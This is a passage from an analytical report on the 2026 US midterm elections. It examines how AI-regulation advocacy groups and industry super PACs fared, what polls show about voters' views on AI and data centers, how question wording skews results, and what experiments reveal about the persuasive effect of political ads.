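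| California, 34th District | Gomez (D) lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist | Leading the Future for Gomez; Guardrails Alliance against him |

Guardrails Alliance's five targets and Tomorrow Together's six all lost, with Husted on both lists. The Democrats Public First backed won in the general election. They included Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law and won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up.

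The Republicans backed by Public First mostly lost. Gage lists defeats for Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Singer in Florida, with Ricketts as the exception.

Alliance for a Better Future also backed three Senate candidates who lost, spending about $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 for Ashley Hinson in Iowa. Gage describes the group as "pro-AI" and an ally of the industry, which is hard to reconcile with its call, when it launched in March, for tougher AI rules than the White House wanted. Whatever its aims in these races, Collins had helped to defeat the moratorium in 2025.

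Both sides claimed success. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future, which had backed 41 winners, answered that 2028 would "show who actually cares". It had just over $20 million left.

### The ads and the national swing

Most of these results would have been much the same without ads about AI. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

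Public First's record is the best evidence that a candidate's party mattered more than the group's support. It backed candidates of both parties for the same cause and spent similar sums on most of them, but its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. If its ads had been decisive, more of the Republicans should have won.

Win rates are even less informative, because a group can reach a high one by choosing candidates who would win anyway. Leading the Future's 41 of 48 is 85 percent, compared with 59 percent for Public First. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in seats widely seen as safe.

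The defeat of all eleven targets is also weak evidence that the spending worked, because ten of them were Republicans in a Democratic year. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown, who beat Husted. Tomorrow Together's ads against Husted came out of a $2.5 million budget for two states, so they can hardly have decided the race.

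Graham's defeat seems the easiest to attribute to AI. Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and she lost by more than 4, a swing of over 22 points. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's spending against her. Voters elsewhere rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you".

But the money arrived in the final weeks, when the seat already looked in danger, so the industry was reacting to Graham's weakness at least as much as causing it. Democrats also won in Texas, another state where they had long lost. Estimating how much the industry's support hurt Graham would require comparing her with Republican candidates in similar states who had no help from the AI industry. Even then, her opponent and her appointment (Trump had chosen her for the race) would complicate the comparison.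 Andrews also ran on children's safety online and phone-free schools.

Gomez's loss is more useful evidence, because he lost to a democratic socialist and a national swing toward Democrats cannot explain that. He was an incumbent with the AI industry's support, but the city's left might have opposed him even without that support. The result fits the idea that industry money had become a liability, but it is one race, and Guardrails Alliance spread $1.2 million across three races.

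The effect of money is easier to see in primaries, because all the candidates belong to the same party and most voters know little about them. In March, Valerie Foushee narrowly won her primary in North Carolina against a progressive challenger, after a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million on her behalf. The margin was small enough that the ads may well have decided the race. The result also mattered for policy because Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, whose leaders had dismissed Trahan's June draft.

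Bores, by contrast, lost despite nearly ten times as much spending from the same network. Public First's primary spending could easily have decided a close race without deciding an expensive one, where the other side was also advertising and voters had seen the candidates' names hundreds of times.

AI could have influenced voters even in races where spending by AI groups did not. More than half of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice. If so, candidates who raised the nonprofits' cause themselves may have helped it at no cost to any super PAC.

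### Two parties after a one-party victory

Public First chose its design because it expected to need Republican votes. It still needs them because Senate Democrats will be four votes short of 60. Hunt's advice to build a broad coalition was self-serving, but Hunt was right that Republican votes would be necessary.

The same design can alienate the network's other allies. In Florida's 25th District, Public First spent three times as much on Singer, a Republican, as Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz, the Democrat who beat him. A Democrat who wants AI regulation could reasonably resent that. If Singer had won, the network would have gained one sympathetic Republican, but the party most willing to regulate AI would have lost a seat. That could have been a bad trade in a closely divided House, but with a Democratic majority of this size, one Democratic seat would have mattered less than a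 Republican co-sponsor.

Tomorrow Together's campaign is the hardest to combine with a two-party strategy. Its four House targets are gone, so winning them over is no longer possible or necessary. The lesson other Republicans draw from the campaign is what matters now. Nearly every House Republican voted for the budget bill in May 2025, and none can take that vote back. If they conclude that groups worried about AI will campaign against them whatever they do next, they lose a reason to cooperate. Conservative organizations such as the Institute for Family Studies would then find it harder to persuade them that the cause isn't a Democratic one.

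Fear could also lead members to support safeguards. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects them to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of industry money. Some Republicans were already uneasy about their party's message on AI. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that it had turned voters off, and that "'beat China' did not resonate at all". A Republican in a competitive seat who believes her may support safeguards to help himself win reelection, and he will want someone to vouch for him. Public First can pay for an ad that does so, but Tomorrow Together probably never will because it is a Democratic group.

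Guardrails Alliance is more open to Republicans. Its founder, Shaunna Thomas, blamed the Trump administration and Republicans for standing with the tech industry, but the group chose its targets by whether the industry supported them, and one was a Democrat. If Leading the Future supports more Democrats in 2028, when they hold the majority and the committees it needs, Guardrails Alliance will target more Democrats by the same standard.

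Democrats and Republicans in Congress were still cooperating on AI in December. More than two dozen House members had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as a cross-party group. Its co-chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran. Members risk almost nothing by joining a caucus, so membership is much weaker evidence of cooperation than a vote for Trahan's floor would be.

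## What polls and experiments say about the messages

Surveys give a better idea than the 2026 elections of what Americans already thought about AI, and experiments can measure how much an advertisement changes those views. The election results could not show whether the AI groups' messages had persuaded anyone, because too many other things influenced voters.

### Worry about AI in the two parties

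In June 2025, the month the Alliance for Secure AI began its separate advertisements for right and left, the two parties were almost equally worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use. The survey sampled 5,023 adults (Pew Research Center, 2025). In earlier years, Democrats had been less concerned than Republicans (Tech Brew, 2025).

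Worry was still high a year later. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a July survey of 1,100 likely voters, found that 63 percent were more concerned than excited and 14 percent were more excited than concerned. This does not prove that worry has increased since Pew's survey, which covered adults in general rather than likely voters.

The parties differ more when pollsters ask what should be done. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, and Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters in May. ScienceBlog covers a survey on whether the government has done enough about AI. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* describes a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group whose board includes Steinhauser of the Alliance.

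| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 | Pew Research Center |
| The AI industry needs guardrails | 82% | 77% | 5 | Tech.co |
| Worried that AI will cost them their job or some hours (people with jobs) | 50% | 32% | 18 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | 18 | Tech Brew |
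| The United States should coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 | Fox News |
| The government has done too little about AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | ScienceBlog |

The gap is smallest on the vaguest questions. Almost anyone can agree that an industry needs guardrails, because the word doesn't commit them to a specific policy. The Future of Life Institute's slogan, "regulate AI", is equally broad, which probably helps it with a mixed audience. Team Human's request for a slowdown by treaty is harder to win support for, since voters overall split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate with other countries at all. Still, a majority of Republicans in the ScienceBlog figures thought the government had done too little, even though their own party was in power.

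Support for regulating AI is separate from trust in the government to do it. In February 2026, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026). The title of Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) suggests that the parties had switched positions on trust in the government. That trust probably depends a good deal on who is president. A Democrat may want strict rules but not trust the Trump administration to write them, which would be a reason to keep state laws. That preference could weaken under a Democratic president.

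Voters did not clearly favor either party on AI. When the Annenberg pollsters asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 22 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans said she would have done about the same on AI regulation, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that voters in November were split on which party would handle AI better, based on a survey of about 80,000 of them.

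These surveys give little sign that Republican and Democratic voters are moving apart on whether AI is dangerous. They differ on how much the government should do and whom they trust to do it. But the questions vary too much between surveys for the results to be combined into a trend.

### A popular cause with a low priority

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI. Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked likely voters to name the biggest issue and then a second choice. One percent named AI first and another 3 percent named it second, compared with 29 percent and 17 percent for the cost of living.

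This helps to explain how Utah's House could shelve HB 286 despite the bill's popularity in its supporters' poll. Legislators risk little by rejecting a popular cause if hardly anyone bases their vote on it. That also gives a group a reason to advertise where most people already agree with it, because an ad might make the issue more important to them without changing anyone's opinion.

Data centers became a much bigger political issue during 2026. The public was about evenly divided on them in September 2025, when a Heatmap poll cited by Brookings (2026) found 44 percent in support. Emerson found that opposition rose from 42 percent in December 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026. Concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year, according to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats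 are unified before the midterms* (2026).

Voters who oppose data centers don't necessarily base their vote on the issue. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll found strong opposition to them, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

### The exit poll of November 2026

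However, NBC reported that 56 percent of voters in the exit poll considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their House vote. Lau and colleagues interpreted this as a "mandate" for lawmakers to address AI policy.

The figure looks less impressive beside the poll's other results. AI and data centers came last of five issues, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026), with government corruption at 90 percent and the cost of living at 89. Voters rated each issue separately, so one person could call all five crucial. Only 23 percent called AI and data centers crucial, compared with about half each for corruption and the cost of living.

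An NBC poll in October had asked for the single most important issue facing the country, and 3 percent chose AI data centers. Out of 1,000 voters, about 560 would say that the subject weighed heavily with them and about 30 would put it first. Both results can be accurate. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the lower figure understates the anger about data centers, because people who blame them for their electricity bills may answer "cost of living". That is plausible, but neither poll asked respondents to explain their answers.

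The item's wording is a bigger problem for the AI groups. Broadband Breakfast and Lau and colleagues call it "AI and data centers". The Associated Press, in the Boston 25 report, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) call it "AI data centers". *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, shortens it to "data centers". The AP and CBS wording deserves some weight because AP and CBS, like NBC, were clients of SSRS, the firm that ran the national voter survey.

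Suppose one voter fears that a data center will dry up her well and another fears that a chatbot will harm his son. If the question was about "AI data centers", only the first voter had a clear reason to say yes. If it was about "AI and data centers", both did, and their answers would look the same. The result doesn't show how many people wanted safety tests for frontier models under either wording.

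Steinhauser argues that the two subjects are closely connected. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' "fear and angst" about losing their jobs to AI and about energy prices. CBS found some support for this: people who thought AI did more harm than good also tended to oppose a data center in their community. But earlier CBS polling had traced the opposition to worries about the environment and resources, which safer AI models would not address.

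The party politics of data centers also differ from those of AI itself. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a Hart Research exit poll, publicized by the advocacy group Climate Power, that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power has an interest in that result, but it contrasts sharply with the even split on AI itself. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated the records of members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

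A group that wants votes from both parties therefore takes a risk if it uses the anger about data centers. Voters care more about data centers than about AI safety, and most Republicans also told CBS they did not want one nearby. But the group would tie AI safety to the one part of AI policy on which Republican and Democratic politicians clearly disagree.

### How the wording leads the answer

Advocacy groups publish polls to show politicians that a position is politically safe, so they have a reason to ask questions that produce large majorities. Alliance for a Better Future announced such a poll when it launched in March 2026. Its announcement omitted the pollster's name, the sample size and the dates. The group claimed that Republican primary voters were especially keen on guardrails but gave no figure for their support.

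In the poll, voters chose between two candidates. One supports AI innovation but wants safeguards for the public, "especially minors", against harmful content and misinformation. The other says the country cannot restrict AI "because it would allow China to get ahead". The candidate who wanted safeguards won, 77 percent to 13.

The first candidate offers innovation, safety and protection for children, with no tradeoffs. The opponent rejects all restrictions, a more extreme stance than the public position of the industry's own super PAC, which calls for a national framework. Even a voter who wanted Congress to replace every state AI law with a modest federal one would have picked the first candidate. The result is therefore no evidence about preemption, the question legislators were fighting over.

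In the polling firm Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), voters had to choose between stricter rules and keeping the US lead over China. A majority chose the rules. More Republicans supported them than opposed them, but there was a clear party gap. This is better evidence for the groups' cause than the 77 percent figure, because the question gave people a reason to answer the other way.

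In the Alliance for a Better Future poll, between 86 and 88 percent of respondents also agreed with each of four statements. The statements were about banning chatbots from discussing ways to commit suicide, making companies liable for dangerous answers, making them liable for a child's suicide, and billionaires "buying off politicians". Poll respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given, particularly when they hear no objection. Because the results were so similar for such different statements, they probably reflect a general hostility to technology companies more than four separate opinions.

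Poll questions can also lead respondents toward the industry's position. In early May 2026, the Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters. It first told them that data centers "power high-speed internet used for everything from remote work, education, and telehealth" to streaming and smartphones. It then asked whether they would favor a new one in their community, and 49 percent said yes while 40 percent said no. In a Gallup survey the same month, cited by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their community.

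Opinion can't have changed that much within a month. The Napolitan question reminded people of services they already use and left out AI, water and electricity bills. Asking about an "AI data center" makes people think of whatever they dislike about AI. Both descriptions are true, so a campaign on either side could quote its preferred poll without lying. Annenberg's pollsters got a third result by recording neutral answers: 49 percent opposed, 21 percent in support and 30 percent neutral.

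It is especially easy to write a bad poll question about preemption, because most people have never thought about the issue. In 2025, a large majority agreed with a one-sided statement from Common Sense Media about forcing states to the sidelines. An industry group could get the opposite result by asking whether companies should follow one clear national standard instead of 50 conflicting ones, and many people would agree with both.

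A fairer question would describe the choice and give each side its best reason:

- Congress should set the rules for AI and stop states from adding stricter ones, because companies would otherwise have to follow many different laws.
- States should be free to add stricter rules, because Congress may act too slowly or set weak standards.

The pollster would randomize the order of the two statements and offer "don't know". If a third of people chose that answer, it would be worth reporting, because it would show how much of the apparent majority on either side comes from the wording.

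### What an advertisement can change

A poll shows how many people agree with a message, but some of them agreed before they heard it. To measure the message's effect, researchers show it to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers with those of people who saw something else.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 campaign ads in 59 experiments with 34,000 people throughout the 2016 presidential campaign. They published the results in 2020 as *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. Some participants watched a campaign ad and others an unrelated commercial. On average, an ad changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed vote intention by about 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect.

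An ad with an effect of 0.7 points persuades seven of every 1,000 people who watch it. If the Future of Life Institute's $1.2 million campaign in North Carolina reached two million adults once each and worked as well as an average 2016 ad, it persuaded 14,000 people, at about $86 each.

Ads about AI could do better than this, because few people have a firm opinion about audits of frontier models, whereas nearly everyone had one about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump by the autumn of 2016. The ads could also do worse, because participants in an experiment have to watch, while viewers at home can look at their phones.

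The effect may not last either. In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize when and how heavily its television ads ran in different media markets. The ads clearly helped Perry, but most of the effect had disappeared a week later. An AI group that advertised in November would waste much of its money if it wanted voters to remember its message when a legislature meets in January.

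Coppock and his coauthors also found that the effect did not vary much with the viewer's party, or with whether the ad was negative or positive. This is discouraging for groups that hope to increase their influence by writing different ads for right and left. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested tailoring more directly in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, published in 2023. They used earlier tests and machine learning to predict which message about a policy would work best on which people, then compared the tailored messages with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the message with the best average result.

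Tappin's team found that tailoring increased the persuasive effect by an average of 70 percent or more when all the messages concerned the same policy. The same gain would have raised the number persuaded by the 2016 ads from seven per 1,000 to about twelve. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies studied, and was smaller when the team used tailoring to choose the policy.

Sorting people by several characteristics worked no better than sorting them by one. This partly supports the Alliance's method, which sorted its audience only by political leaning, through the choice of channel. But Tappin's team had measured which messages worked for whom. A strategist who only guesses that conservatives will respond to messages about killer robots and liberals to messages about job losses may be wrong, and could then do worse than a group that shows everyone the same good ad.

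### Whether to mention catastrophe

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. If they are right, groups that care about both would have to choose between them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its present harms or about its benefits.

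Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms throughout, which agrees with the finding that the public ranks existential risk low. But the first result weakens one argument for leaving existential risk out of an ad. The Future of Life Institute could probably have mentioned superintelligence in its spots about work and childhood without making viewers care less about either.

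The experiments leave open whether mentioning catastrophe would have helped. They measured worry, and a worried person may still oppose a particular law or think nothing can be done. Reading a headline is also different from hearing Steve Bannon or a bereaved mother speak. The groups need to know whether warnings of catastrophe persuade Republicans more than Democrats, as the Alliance's choice of clips for Fox and Newsmax implied, but the main finding is about people in general.

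A useful test would randomly assign Republicans and Democrats to groups. Each group would see the same request, for instance that outside experts test models before release, but with a different reason for it: children, jobs or loss of control. A control group would see an unrelated ad. The researchers would ask everyone about the policy straight away and again two weeks later.

A test comparing two ads needs far more people than most polls have. With 500 people watching each ad, researchers can reliably detect only differences in support of about nine percentage points or more, so a campaign that tests messages on 1,000 people can easily pick a winner by luck. To detect a two-point difference, researchers need nearly 10,000 people per ad, and that many from each party to get separate results for Republicans and Democrats.

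### Ads aimed at legislators

None of these polls and experiments measured whether advertisements aimed at legislators change votes in Congress. The Alliance bought advertising time in Washington, and Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Lori Trahan's constituents to call her. Either campaign could have worked without persuading any voters, if a legislator saw the ad and expected a backlash from constituents, or failed despite persuading many, because the legislator never heard from them.

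Experiments can test such questions. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. An AI group could test its ads in a similar way by listing the legislators who had not taken a position on a bill, advertising only in the districts of a randomly chosen half, and comparing how the two halves voted.

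The small number of undecided members makes such a test very difficult in Congress. If 40 House members were undecided, ads targeted 20 of them, and half of the other 20 voted yes, the ads would have to change about 9 of the 20 targeted votes for researchers to be confident of detecting an effect, and few ads are that powerful. With 400 state legislators, half of them targeted, a difference of 14 percentage points would be enough. Researchers could run such a test if several states considered frontier AI bills at once, but they would have to compare legislators within each state because the bills and the politics differ.

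Television signals also cross district lines, and legislators talk to each other, so some in the comparison group would hear about the campaign. Online ads limited to particular districts would reduce the spillover across district lines. Choosing whole media markets at random would too, but it would leave fewer units to compare.

A group that wants to advertise in every district could still run an experiment by randomly choosing which districts get the ads first. During the early weeks, it would count constituents' calls, public statements and new cosponsors in both sets of districts. Cosponsoring is easier to study than a final vote because members can do it in any week. The group could also test ads in Washington by randomly choosing the weeks in which they ran, but with only one city, it would need many weeks to separate the ads' effect from that of the news.
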